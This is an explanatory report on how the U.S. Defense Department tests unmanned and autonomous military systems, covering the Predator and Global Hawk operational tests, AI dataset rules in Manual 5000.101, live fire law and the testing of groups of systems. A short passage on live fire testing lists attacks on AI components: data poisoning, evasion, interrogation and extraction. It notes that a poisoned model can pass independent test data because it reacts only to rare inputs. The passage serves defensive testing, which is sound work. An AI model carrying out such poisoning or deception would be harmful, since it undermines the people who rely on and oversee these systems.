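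Testers also have to work out who the typical user is. A crewed patrol boat is used by its crew, but the user of the example boat might be a petty officer ashore who supervises several boats and looks at each for a few minutes an hour. If she watched one boat continuously during the test, the system would probably look safer than it is.

The program pays for the test from its own budget, but a program on the oversight list can't drop a difficult scenario or make other changes once testing has begun without the Director's approval. If testers lose data that the plan requires, the test remains incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. These rules can delay testers who want to investigate immediately when an autonomous system does something strange. If the Director's on-site representatives can't be reached in time, however, the test lead may go ahead and inform them afterward.

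Congress and the Secretary receive the same final report from the Director. The Secretary may attach comments but not edit it. If the department decides to use the system in operations before it decides on full-rate production, the Director must report as soon as practicable after the first decision. This has happened with unmanned aircraft, which commanders have often wanted before testing was finished.

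### The Predator

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven surveillance drone that a pilot flew from a ground station. Air Force testers completed an operational assessment of it in June 1998. To find risks before the initial operational test, they compared the program's requirements with data from missions in 1996 and 1997, including flights from a base in Hungary.

DOT&E lists its report on the later operational testing under September 2001. Thomas Christie became Director that July. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's 2001 annual report, he recalled that Senator Warner had warned him at his confirmation hearing against another problem like the M-16.

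Christie's office concluded that the Predator "is not operationally effective or suitable," as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001), an article in a left-wing political magazine, gives some of the reasons. In rain, the aircraft located targets poorly and its communications were ineffective, and its low speed and altitude made it easy to shoot down. The article also says the Predator could not perform its mission at night, but it paraphrases this finding and omits the conditions and numbers behind it.

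Air Force testers, by contrast, considered the program troubled but the aircraft effective and suitable enough for military use, according to Inside Defense's *Predator UAV Given Poor Review Pentagon Testers*. When the Director's findings became public, U.S. forces were already flying Predators against the Taliban in Afghanistan.

### The Global Hawk Block 30

The Global Hawk test has a much fuller public record. The Block 30 version carried cameras and an imaging radar, and some aircraft also had a receiver for intercepting radar and radio signals. The Air Force wanted a group of three aircraft to watch an area almost continuously. It required useful coverage for 55% of a 30-day deployment, or 396 hours.

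DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011) describes the test, which ran from October 4 to December 14, 2010. An operational Air Force reconnaissance wing flew four low-rate production aircraft. It completed 18 of 21 scheduled missions, totaling 285 flight hours, over desert, forest, coast and arctic terrain. The wing flew two or three missions a week for four weeks, as it would in peacetime, then attempted five consecutive 28-hour missions, as it would in a war. Intelligence analysts graded 1,138 images for useful content and another 182 for resolution.

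The testers lacked the resources to fly almost continuously for 30 days, so they put the reliability data into an accredited simulation, which predicted 27% coverage, less than half the requirement. In a real seven-day surge, three aircraft with normal supplies from their home base provided 39% coverage. Even at the peacetime pace, the wing provided only 42% of its assigned coverage. Important parts failed often, crews abandoned missions, and spares ran out.

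The sensors gave mixed results. The daylight camera took sharp pictures at up to 80 kilometers and the radar at up to 200 kilometers. The signals receiver detected 62% of threat radar signals but only 34% of the radio transmissions that testers had scripted (3,601 of 10,719). It produced 14 location estimates from those radio detections, and only seven of the marked areas contained the transmitter. Its full capabilities were available 48% of the time.

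The testers also followed each signals task through to the intelligence report a commander would receive. By this measure, 40 of 152 radar tasks and 6 of 75 communications tasks succeeded. Untrained analysts and immature procedures contributed to the failures, so the figures reflect more than the receiver's performance. Only one of the four aircraft carried a receiver, and some of the receiver's instability may have been specific to that unit.

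The Director, J. Michael Gilmore, judged the testing adequate. He found the system neither operationally effective for near-continuous surveillance nor operationally suitable. It had fully or partly met four of its five key performance parameters, but he concluded that meeting them did not guarantee success in every mission. One parameter counted as met although the infrared camera fell short of its required resolution, because officials had already accepted that limitation.

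As with the Predator, the Air Force's testers were less critical. Military Periscope (2011), relaying a report in *Aviation Week*, quotes the head of the Air Force test center as calling the system "effective with significant limitations" but not suitable. *Global Hawk Block 30 Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Results* (2011), which defends the program, points out that the test assessed the system only as it was at the end of 2010.

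DOT&E reported that by late 2011 the simulation projected 45% coverage once more spare parts arrived. In August 2011, however, the Air Force halted a later operational test, this one of an upgrade, because of a serious fault in the software for commanding and controlling the aircraft. Developmental testers had already found the fault but underestimated its effect on real missions, which is the kind of mistake that a separate operational test is meant to catch.

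The Air Force had already sent Block 30 aircraft to three overseas locations in early 2011, before the Director's report came out. The full-rate production decision was delayed first by budget uncertainty and then, according to DOT&E, by a proposal to end production and retire the fleet. DOT&E later reported that the Air Force had corrected most of the reliability problems but had never run a comprehensive follow-on test to verify all the major fixes. It found the later Block 40 aircraft suitable for non-continuous operations, a less demanding standard than the one Block 30 had failed.

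### Failures of aircraft and failures of autonomy

Poor suitability is common in crewed systems too. The *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2004 counted 36 of 126 systems since 1983 as less than suitable. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each Global Hawk failure would have happened with a pilot aboard.

| Shortfall | Where it lay | Would an onboard pilot have made a difference? |
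|---|---|---|
| Frequent part failures and too few spares | Reliability and support | No |
| Missed signals and repeated sensor resets | Sensor | No |
| No equipment to prevent or remove ice | Aircraft | No |
| Poor communications and no live weather or traffic display on the ground | Links and control station | Partly, since a pilot could see some of this directly |
| No way to sense and avoid other aircraft | Missing automation | Yes, by looking out |
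| No way to load a new mission plan after takeoff | Missing automation | Yes, by changing course |

The last two rows come closest to failures of autonomy, but they describe functions the aircraft lacked rather than bad decisions it made. Global Hawk could taxi, take off, fly and land automatically by following a plan. Preparing that plan for a new mission took about four weeks. If an urgent target appeared, the pilot on the ground could take manual control, though this increased the risk. If the aircraft lost contact, it followed preset procedures for returning to a base. The Predator's reported failings also involved weather, communications and vulnerability to attack.

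The two cases are therefore good evidence that an initial operational test can expose weak sensors and poor reliability in uncrewed aircraft, but almost no evidence that it can expose bad autonomous decisions. There were also too few flights to reveal rare wrong decisions. If a decision-making Global Hawk had completed all 18 missions without a wrong decision, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of only about 88% success per mission, at 90% confidence. The 18 missions could reveal much more about coverage and signal detection, because those produced hundreds or thousands of measurements.

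### Whether combat use refutes a bad test result

Supporters of the Predator and Global Hawk could argue that the tests missed their value. Commanders kept asking for the aircraft, and even part-day camera coverage of the battlefield can greatly help troops who would otherwise have none. Losing a drone also does not kill a pilot. The verdict on Global Hawk depended on the demanding standard of near-continuous coverage, and units could still use its images at a slower pace. AccessWDUN reported that the analyst John Pike thought the Air Force had spent five years judging the Predator worth fixing rather than abandoning.

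The same news report shows why this does not refute the Director's findings. Users had learned to work around the Predator's known flaws, for example by keeping it on the ground unless the weather was perfect. A record of successful missions leaves out the missions that nobody attempted. Suppose a commander wants the example boat to patrol on each of 100 days. Her staff keep it in harbor on the 40 roughest days, and it completes 54 of the other 60 patrols. Its recorded success rate is 90%, but it completed a patrol on only 54% of the days she wanted one.

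One of the Director's concerns also proved justified in combat. The Pentagon acknowledged losing about 20 Predators, and an Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that most had gone down over enemy territory. Predators could fly above the range of many weapons, but their images were then less clear.

Officials need to know whether a flawed system is worth having, which combat use can show, and where it fails, which tests can show. Combat use can also reveal limitations if someone records what commanders requested as well as what they received, as the assessment of the communications-relay Global Hawks did. A 2017 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, helps officials judge a system's value by allowing a service to send Congress a comparison with the older equipment alongside the Director's report, if the data already exist. Neither combat use nor testing works well for assessing autonomous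 behavior unless people also record the conditions in which they chose not to trust the system.

### What Manual 5000.101 adds for autonomous systems

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued with Instruction 5000.98 on December 9, 2024, covers operational and live fire testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. The instruction's paragraph on AI-enabled systems refers instead to a manual numbered 5000.97, which may mislead readers looking for this one. Apart from rules on attacks against AI components and on monitoring after fielding, Manual 5000.101's main additions concern test data and the people who work with the system.

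The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs of ships labeled by type. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department plans to extend the manual to these methods when test procedures for them mature. The exclusion of generative AI is not complete, since the manual still includes instructions for testers to plan for "hallucinations," which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

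The exclusion could apply to only part of a system. If the example boat learned to recognize ships from labeled photographs and to steer by trial and error in a simulator, the manual would cover its classifier but not its steering. The boat would still need operational testing under Instruction 5000.98, but testers would have no specific procedures for the steering.

For the parts it does cover, the department distinguishes four datasets:

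| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking how well it is learning and adjusting the settings that control learning | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measuring the trained model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging how it would perform in operations | Testers, but not developers |

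The independent set must contain no examples from the other three sets. It should include conditions like those in the training data, unfamiliar conditions, and some false or faulty inputs. For the boat, it might include pictures of familiar cargo ships, pictures of a type of ferry missing from the training data, and pictures taken through a salt-covered lens.

Developers can overstate the classifier's accuracy without cheating if they use the same test set to choose a version and to report its score. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which is right 90% of the time, and score them all on the same 400 images. Chance will typically move a score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will be close to 93%, which overstates that version's accuracy by almost three points. Testing it on new images would give a score of about 90%, on average.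 The new images become less useful as a check each time testers report detailed results to developers who then adjust the model, so testers need to keep adding examples. The department calls for the independent test set to grow over time.

The rules leave some gaps. Two video frames taken a second apart are different examples, so putting one in the training set and the other in the independent set wouldn't break the rule against shared examples. But a model that had effectively memorized the scene would score well. Testers would do better to separate the data by vessel, place and day. The manual is also inconsistent about access. It has developers and testers share the test set, then tells test organizations to withhold "the test datasets," which makes sense only if the withholding rule refers to the independent set. And the program manager, who has a stake in the result, appoints the trusted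 agent who helps testers identify and maintain the test data.

The department also requires tests of the model together with the rest of the system and its users, because a good score on stored images does not show that the boat works. A wrong classification at sea can send the boat after the wrong vessel and change everything it sees next, whereas the next image in a dataset is the same whatever the classifier decides.

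With crewed systems, testers could assume that a person would handle surprises. With autonomous systems, they have to measure whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. They also measure whether users notice unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Other measures for users include how often the system performs unintended tasks and whether users have confidence in it.

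The department sets no pass marks for these measures and leaves the methods largely to the testers. Testers could pause a simulated patrol at random moments, ask the supervisor what the boat will do next, and compare her answers with what it then does. To measure recovery, they could make the boat behave unexpectedly and time how long she takes to intervene.

Surprises are hard to repeat, though, because after one staged fault a supervisor will be watching for the next. To show at 90% confidence that typical supervisors recover from at least 90% of surprises, testers would need 22 successes without a failure. If each person can be surprised only once, they would need 22 supervisors, which may be more than the first units have. When the boat is out of contact, no supervisor can react, so testers have to measure whether it can recognize the problem and stop safely by itself.

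## Live fire testing when there is no crew

An enemy may shoot at a boat, jam its radio or mislead its software, even if the boat can recognize a problem and stop safely. Live fire testing covers these risks. Congress required it by law in 1986, after a dispute over how realistically the Army had tested the Bradley, an armored troop carrier. The main worry then was that soldiers would die inside their vehicles.

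### From one part to a loaded vehicle

Susceptibility is how likely an enemy is to hit a system, and vulnerability is how much damage a hit does. Decoys reduce a drone's susceptibility, for example, and a second fuel pump its vulnerability. Lethality is the damage a weapon does to its target. The glossary of Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 defines susceptibility as the ability to avoid an attack, which reverses the usual meaning, so anyone comparing test reports has to check whether high susceptibility is good or bad.

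The usual calculation multiplies two probabilities:

**chance of loss = chance of a hit × chance that a hit destroys the system**

Suppose the enemy hits a drone on 4% of its missions, and half of those hits destroy it. The force then loses a drone on 2% of missions, or once every 50 missions on average. Halving either probability would reduce losses to one every 100 missions. Shooting at the drone on a range shows only what a hit does. Testers have to estimate the chance of a hit in other ways, for example by measuring how well a radar can detect the drone.

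The detailed procedures are in DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.99. For the example boat, testers might work up from parts to the whole system like this:

1. They fire fragments at single components, such as a battery, a camera housing and a piece of hull.
2. They fire at the steering gear while it is running, to see whether damage to the motor also disables its controller.
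3. They cut a cable or switch off a pump on a complete boat, which shows the effect of losing that part without sinking anything.
4. They attack a complete boat with its normal fuel and software aboard. The department calls this a full-up system-level test.

Only the full-up test is likely to reveal a long chain of damage, such as a small fire that melts the power cable to the main computer. But the test may destroy the boat, so testers try to find the simple faults earlier. A mission-based risk assessment helps them choose what to shoot at. They list the functions the mission depends on, the parts that provide them and the attacks that could reach those parts. Losing the only cable between the camera and the computer, for example, would matter more than losing a searchlight.

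Testers also measure recovery, meaning how long it takes to repair the damage and resume the mission. Sailors on a crewed ship put out fires and plug leaks, but the example boat can rely only on any automatic pumps and extinguishers it has. A slow leak that two sailors could stop in minutes might sink it. Results from a crewed boat with the same hull could therefore make the unmanned version look less vulnerable than it is.

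### Which unmanned systems the law covers

Under Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a "covered system" may not go beyond low-rate production until testers have completed realistic survivability testing and the Secretary of Defense has reported on it to Congress. Testers fire munitions at a system loaded for combat, with "primary emphasis on testing vulnerability with respect to potential user casualties." They must also give "equal consideration" to the system's susceptibility and combat performance, which is in tension with the primary emphasis on user casualties.

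The survivability requirement covers any major system that has "features designed to provide some degree of protection to users in combat." Whether a system is major depends mainly on expected spending. Since 2008, the Secretary has also been able to designate any other system for coverage. Without that designation, an unmanned vehicle with no features to protect users falls outside the requirement, however much it costs.

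Some cases are less clear, because Congress did not define "users" as people aboard. If a large drone's program includes an armored control station, the operators inside are users and the armor protects them. A robotic truck that sometimes carries soldiers could also qualify. Keeping operators at a distance probably does not count as protecting them, because then most long-range weapons would qualify and the condition would exclude very little. The law's emphasis on casualties also supports this narrower reading.

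Congress set different conditions for weapons. A "major munitions program" or a "missile program" needs realistic lethality testing, in which testers fire the weapon at suitable targets. A munitions program is major if the department plans to buy more than a million rounds or if it counts as a major system. The law does not define a missile program or set a minimum size for one. Whether a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes, needs lethality testing therefore depends largely on how officials classify it. If it is a missile, it needs the testing even in small numbers. If it is some other munition, it probably doesn't unless the program is very large. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* a plan to buy about 60,000 small drones. That total covers several manufacturers and is only 6%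 of the million-round threshold.

| System | Survivability testing by law | Lethality testing by law |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol boat that never carries people | Only if the Secretary designates it | No |
| Large armed drone with an armored control station | Possibly, if it is a major system and the station is part of it | Not for the drone, but its missiles may need it |
| Robotic truck with armor for occasional passengers | Yes, if it is a major system | No |
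| One-way attack drone | Only if the Secretary designates it | Yes if it is a missile; otherwise only if the munitions program is major |

The same requirements apply to an upgrade of one of these systems if the Secretary expects it to significantly affect survivability or lethality. New targeting software for an attack drone could therefore require new lethality tests.

The Secretary can waive the tests if they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical," but must tell Congress how the department will evaluate the system instead. For a covered system, the department can fire at components and subsystems and combine the results with design analysis, simulation and combat data. The Secretary normally has to certify the waiver before Milestone B, so a program usually can't wait for early test results before seeking one. In wartime or during a mobilization, the President can suspend any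 part of this section of the law.

The waiver is easier to justify for an expensive ship than for a cheap drone, because a program would struggle to show that destroying a few cheap drones costs too much. Cheap drones mostly go without survivability testing because the law does not cover them.

### What the Director can require

The department's own policy covers more systems than the law does. Instruction 5000.98 applies live fire testing to any system that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions" and is critical to the department's operations, even if the system has no features to protect users. An offensive weapon also needs survivability testing if the enemy is likely to defend actively against it. This would include most one-way attack drones, since an enemy will usually try to shoot them down or jam them. It is unclear whether the policy covers the unarmed example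 boat, because the boat does not directly do any of the four things listed, though it might disrupt the missions of the vessels it follows.

The Director approves the live fire plans of programs on the oversight list and can add a small program to the list if it attracts enough official interest or provides a critical capability. The Director could therefore insist on jamming tests for a cheap drone, but only the Secretary can make the drone a covered system. Unless the Secretary does so, the survivability provisions of Section 4172 do not delay its production.

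This influence may also be shrinking. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing or ended, but staff in the Director's office warned that the services could use faster acquisition pathways to avoid live fire requirements. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its test policies by the end of the year. The department could narrow its wider coverage without a vote in Congress.

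### What a destructive test is worth

The value of destroying a system in a test depends on what its commander would learn and how many others there are. The prices and fleet sizes in this comparison are invented:

| | Crewed aircraft | Reusable drone | One-way attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each | $100 million | $30 million | $5,000 |
| Fleet | 200 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Number destroyed in testing | 1 | 1 | 50 |
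| Cost of those destroyed | $100 million | $30 million | $250,000 |
| Share of the fleet's price | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

A destructive test of the crewed aircraft can show whether a hit is likely to kill the crew or leave them time to land or escape. The commander needs to know this before sending people on a mission, and Congress intended the testing to provide this information.

No life depends directly on the test result for the reusable drone, and destroying one takes the largest share of its fleet. The test is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents enough losses to cover the drone it destroys. With the earlier figures, the force loses one drone every 50 missions, which costs an average of $600,000 per mission. If the test leads to a repair that halves the chance that a hit destroys the drone, it saves $300,000 per mission. Those savings would cover the destroyed drone after 100 missions,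 excluding the cost of the repair and the test range. If the enemy hits the drone only once in 1,000 missions, the same repair would take 4,000 missions to do so. Component shots may therefore be enough for a drone that patrols quiet areas.

One-way drones are cheap to destroy, but testers may learn little from shooting at them in flight, since almost any hit will bring one down. Firing at a crate of them would be more useful. Although the drones carry no crew, soldiers may store them nearby, and a fragment that sets off a battery or warhead could kill those soldiers.

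Lethality tests would also help the commander decide how many drones to launch. If each drone has a 40% chance of destroying a target, and they succeed or fail independently, five drones have a better than 90% chance of destroying it. If enemy defenses stop half of them on the way, each drone's chance falls to 20%, and the commander needs 11 to keep the overall chance above 90%. At $5,000 per drone, that raises the price per target from $25,000 to $55,000. The department similarly says in Instruction 5000.98 that the lethality of many systems depends heavily on what they must do to survive.

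People outside the department may find it hard to check how it makes these choices for real systems. Two members of Congress have asked Secretary Hegseth to justify classifying weapon reports from the Director's office that used to be unclassified, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

### Attacks on networks, signals and software

Because an enemy can also disable a system without firing at it, DoD extends survivability testing in Manual 5000.99 to cyberattacks, jamming, lasers, high-power microwaves, and chemical, biological and nuclear effects. Some of these tests are cooperative, with testers openly looking for weaknesses under agreed conditions. In adversarial tests, a team plays the enemy while a military unit tries to carry out its mission. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department has also issued a manual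 for cyber developmental testing, an earlier stage, that covers all its systems.

Testers plan cyberattacks according to the access an enemy might have. They consider an attacker with both physical and virtual access, one with virtual access alone, and one with neither, but not one with physical access alone. This gap may not matter much on a crewed ship, because the crew would stop a stranger. But someone with no password or network connection could still board an unattended boat, so this case is worth adding.

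The boat may depend on satellite navigation and a link to shore, so testers need to know what it does without them. But a powerful jammer on a test range can also affect navigation for nearby airliners. Testers may have to use weaker signals or feed false signals directly into the boat, and then judge whether the results would hold in a real attack.

In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense adds attacks on AI components to the live fire requirements and names four kinds:

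- Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that developers use to train or check a model.
- Evasion, in which someone deceives a finished model, perhaps by disguising a warship so that the boat classifies it as a fishing vessel.
- Interrogation, in which someone queries a model to learn about it.
- Extraction, which in computer security usually means stealing a model or the data behind it. The department's glossary describes ordinary data analysis instead.

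Poisoning does not fit the normal order of live fire testing, because an attacker may corrupt the training data before there is a system to shoot at. A poisoned system may also score well on the independent test data, since the corrupted examples may affect its response only to rare inputs that are missing from those data, so testers also have to check where the training data came from and who could change them. The department requires program managers to give testers access to the training data, and tells testers to examine suppliers and the tools developers use to build software.

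### When damage changes a decision

If a hit destroys the radar on a crewed boat, the crew know it is gone and can slow down. An autonomous boat bases its decisions on its sensor data, so the same damage may change what it tries to do. Suppose it loses its radar in fog and its camera detects nothing. The software treats this as clear water and speeds up, and the boat may hit another vessel even though its engine and steering still work.

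Partial damage can be more dangerous than complete failure. Software can easily detect that a camera has stopped sending pictures. If an explosion turns the camera by two degrees, the pictures still look normal, but the boat's estimate of the position of a vessel five kilometers away will be off by about 175 meters. The boat might then follow the wrong ship or pass too close to the one it was meant to follow.

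Losing the radio link can also change a boat's decisions. Designers have to give the boat a rule for this, such as continuing the patrol, waiting or, like Global Hawk, returning to base. If an enemy learns that the boats always return, it could end their patrol by jamming the link, without damaging anything. If the boats continue, the supervisor may be unable to stop one that is making a mistake.

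Testers need to record what an unmanned boat's software decides after an attack, as well as which functions still work. DoD Manual 5000.99 lists communications, firepower and mobility among the effects to evaluate. An unarmed boat could keep its communications and mobility and still pursue the wrong vessel. Firing at a moored boat with its decision software switched off would not reveal that error. Under Manual 5000.101, test plans must allow for conditions that push the system outside its expected limits, and testers must support safeguards such as switching to a safer mode. They can damage a sensor during a patrol and see whether the boat detects the damage and switches modes.

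When a live attack would be too expensive or impractical, testers may use a common shortcut called a "white card," a simulated event that they announce to the people taking part. For example, they may tell a crew that its radar has failed, and the crew can act accordingly. This does not work when there is no crew, because the boat's software will carry on as before unless testers change the data it receives.

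### How much testing an expendable system needs

There is a good case for testing expendable drones lightly. Their users expect to lose them, nobody is aboard, and the result of a direct hit is fairly predictable. The $250,000 that pays for 50 test drones in the earlier example could instead buy 50 drones for combat. Manufacturers may also change the design before testers finish their report, and soldiers can learn from combat which drones work.

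This argument is convincing for bullets and fragments, because a hole in one drone does not damage the next. It is much weaker for jamming and deception. If every drone uses the same receiver and software, a method that defeats one may defeat them all. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones at a target and each has a 20% chance of destroying it. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.8%. If the enemy also has a jammer that stops the entire group in three attacks out of ten, that chance falls to about 69%, and adding more drones could not raise it above 70%.

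Buying from several manufacturers reduces this risk, but only if their drones do not share the vulnerable part. Engineers can also correct a software fault after an enemy first exploits it in combat, if they can identify it. That may be difficult with one-way drones, which do not return with their data. If 20 of them disappear, the unit that launched them may not know whether the enemy shot them down, jammed them or led them to the wrong target.

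The price of one drone is therefore a poor guide to how much testing the fleet needs. Testers could skip most of the shooting and spend the money on testing the drones against jamming, cyberattacks and deceptive inputs, which usually leave the drone intact for another test. If all 10,000 drones are nearly identical, testers need only a few to look for a weakness that affects the whole fleet.

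## Testing groups of unmanned systems

A jammer can defeat a whole group of drones if they all use the same receiver. A group can also fail with no enemy present, because its members affect one another. The usual test stages can miss these failures because they end by judging each system individually, even when it will operate as part of a system of systems.

A group of unmanned vehicles can be less reliable than each vehicle in it. If ten vehicles each succeed on 99% of missions and the group needs all ten, the group will succeed on only about 90% of missions, assuming that the vehicles fail independently. That figure also assumes that each vehicle performs as well in the group as it did alone, which testing vehicles separately can't show.

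In its guidebook, the Department of Defense tells testers to check whether independently developed unmanned systems can work as a team. This is necessary because the software has to settle matters that crews would settle by radio, such as which of two boats following the same vessel will stay with it.

### Two boats that both give way

Two of the example boats are following a speedboat, each from 1,000 meters away. To avoid wasting a boat, the designers designed each one to return to patrol if the other is closer to the speedboat. Both boats broadcast their distance from the speedboat every ten seconds.

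Just after a broadcast, the speedboat accelerates away from both boats. Nine seconds later, each boat is 1,050 meters from it. Boat A compares its current distance with the last figure it received from boat B, 1,000 meters, and calculates that B is closer. B makes the same comparison and calculates that A is closer. Both turn back, so neither follows the speedboat.

Each boat followed its rule correctly, and both reports were accurate when sent. The failure is an example of emergent behavior, which arises from interactions between members of a group and does not exist in any member alone.

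Testers could easily miss this fault if they tested each boat separately. If they test boat A with a crewed boat standing in for B, A gives way as it should and the crew keep following the speedboat. B passes the same test. The fault appears only when both boats apply the rule to each other. Engineers could fix it by making each boat wait for the other's agreement before it leaves. If the radio then failed, both boats would stay with the speedboat, which would tie up an extra boat but wouldn't lose the speedboat.

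Emergent behavior can also be useful. *An Ontology for Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira and Tejeda, 2011) classifies it by whether designers planned it and whether they want it. When twenty boats divide a search area among themselves, the behavior is planned and desirable, and testers can set a pass mark for it. Losing the speedboat is neither planned nor desirable, and testers can't set a pass mark for a failure nobody has thought of. To recognize and explain unexpected behavior, they have to run the group in varied situations and record what each boat received and decided.

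It is also hard to measure how well a test process identifies emergent behavior. In *A Cost Model for Testing Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems*, Deonandan (2011) considers using accuracy as the measure, but asks how anyone could determine it if the behavior is unexpected.

### How sound systems combine badly

An interface is the agreed way for two systems to exchange data or commands. Both systems can follow the agreed format and still interpret a number differently. Suppose a drone reports a vessel's bearing from true north, and a boat reads it as measured from magnetic north. Where true and magnetic north differ by 10 degrees, the boat will misplace a vessel five kilometers from the drone by about 870 meters.

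Shared data can also make a group too confident. Suppose a boat classifies a vessel as a warship, and its classifications are right 80% of the time. If a drone with the same accuracy independently agrees, the chance that the vessel is a warship rises to about 94%, assuming that warships and merchant ships are equally common. If the drone only repeated the boat's report, the chance is still 80%. A third system that receives both messages can't distinguish these cases unless the messages show where each judgment came from.

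Unmanned vehicles can make conflicting decisions even when their data are correct. For example, one program might require its boat to stay at least 500 meters from any other vessel, while another requires its relay craft to stay within 300 meters of the boat it serves. As the relay approaches, the boat moves away, and the relay follows. The pair may leave the patrol area even though each vehicle is meeting its own program's requirements.

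The department's guidebook lists conditions that make such problems harder, including data that arrive late over radio links and systems that often change tasks.

*Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) points out that the members of a group may also be at different stages of development. If a finished drone and a prototype boat fail in a joint test, testers may struggle to tell whether the interface is wrong or the boat is unfinished. They can use a simulated boat until the real one is ready, but the simulation will reflect the boat its designers intend to build, which may differ from the finished one.

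Systems run by separate program offices are difficult even to bring together for a test. If three programs each have a suitable version available for three months of the year, and nobody coordinates the dates, all three versions will be available in the same month only about once every five years. A joint test therefore needs someone who can make a program hold a version back or deliver it early, and someone has to pay for the delay.

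### Ten systems, 1,013 combinations

Ten different systems can form 45 pairs, because each can pair with nine others and the resulting 90 counts every pair twice. For groups of any size, each system is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. One contains no systems and ten contain only one, which leaves 1,013 combinations of two or more.

The numbers grow quickly if each system has two software versions in service and testers want to cover five environments:

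| What varies | Pairs | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Systems only | 45 | 1,013 |
| Systems and two software versions | 180 | 59,028 |
| Systems, versions and five environments | 900 | 295,140 |

At one hour per trial, testers could run every pair in the last row in about five and a half weeks of continuous testing. Running every combination would take almost 34 years.

Testing unmanned systems only in pairs would be a reasonable start, much as software testers cover pairs of conditions, but it can miss failures that occur only when three systems operate together. Suppose a radio channel can carry 100 messages a second and each of three boats sends 40. Any two boats send 80, so every pair passes. All three send 120, and the channel loses messages.

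Ten different systems can form 1,013 groups of two or more. If the ten are identical boats, there are only nine possible groups, one for each size from two to ten, though the boats' positions and tasks can still vary in many ways.

### Designing combinations out

Testers can ignore a combination of systems if they can show that the systems do not affect one another. Whether they can show this depends mainly on the architecture, which Ferreira and colleagues define as a system's principal design decisions. These include which systems may exchange data, what messages they may send and which commands they must obey.

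Engineers could divide ten systems into two groups of five and allow no communication between the groups. Each group has 26 combinations of two or more systems, so testers would have 52 to consider instead of 1,013. Alternatively, all ten could communicate only through a central controller, using a short list of permitted messages. Engineers would then have ten connections to check instead of as many as 45.

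These designs have drawbacks. Two groups that can't communicate also can't warn each other. A central controller can delay messages, or it can fail and leave all ten systems without orders. Designers may accept these drawbacks if freer communication would produce more behaviors than anyone could test.

Testers also have to check that the separation works. They can send a boat a forbidden command and confirm that it ignores the command. But boats that never exchange data still share water and radio frequencies, and if both groups follow the same vessel, they may collide. An argument that 961 combinations are irrelevant therefore has to cover physical effects as well as data links.

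### What testers reported at Fort Hood

Much of the early American work on testing groups of unmanned systems came from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From August 10 to 12, 2009, its researchers led a workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, hosted by the Army's Operational Test Command. The University of Southern California and the University of Texas at Arlington supported them. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the military participants included the Robotic Systems Joint Program Office, along with development and test organizations from the Army, Navy and Air Force.

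The researchers asked the participants to name the key challenges in testing unmanned and autonomous systems. The participants answered in turn around the table, and the researchers grouped similar answers and checked the result with them. The 14 challenges fall roughly into five areas:

| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Planning | Competing constraints such as budget, range time and airspace; involving testers early; assessing risk |
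| Knowledge | No established body of methods and lessons; inexperienced testers |
| Running tests | Reproducing realistic conditions; dealing with failures as they happen; safety |
| Data and records | Identifying the essential data; coping with too much data; tracking the versions of everything relevant to the test |
| Consequences | Undesirable emergent behavior; effects that are hard to foresee, including cultural and ethical ones; staying involved after a test to find causes |

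Emergent behavior is the only problem on the list that clearly comes from interaction, and it can also occur among the parts of one vehicle. Most of the other problems could also arise in testing a single crewed aircraft. The list is good evidence of what worried practitioners, but weaker evidence that groups need an entirely different kind of testing.

It also comes from one meeting. In a roundtable, people hear earlier answers before giving their own, which can make them seem to agree more than they do. Ferreira and colleagues do not report how many people attended or how many raised each challenge, so readers cannot tell a widespread problem from one person's complaint. They list no contractors among the participants, although they say contractors are important to testing and best understand their own systems. The participants rated a separate list of ideas as high, medium or low, but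 those ratings measured interest in future work on each idea, not the severity of a problem.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome too, because they were developing a tool for the people they were questioning. They acknowledge that further work was needed to check whether the list included every critical challenge.

### PATFrame and its cost model

The tool was the Prescriptive and Adaptive Testing Framework, or PATFrame. The three universities and the company SoftStar Systems proposed it with Defense Department funding. Valerdi (2010) described it as a software dashboard to help testers make decisions. It was meant to compare the best test strategies in theory with the best ones in use, then recommend improvements. It would also predict when a test setup needed to change.

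One part of the project was a cost model. Deonandan, Valerdi and colleagues, in *Cost and Risk Considerations for Test and Evaluation*, proposed a model that would estimate effort from measurable features of a test, much as an appraiser estimates the price of a house from its size and location. Deonandan then worked out the inputs in a master's thesis at MIT:

- Planners would enter eight measures of size: the numbers of requirements, mission scenarios, critical operational issues, performance measures, systems, interfaces, tests and stakeholders.
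- They would rate 20 other influences on cost, such as the level of autonomy, the maturity of the technology, the experience of the staff and the availability of test resources.

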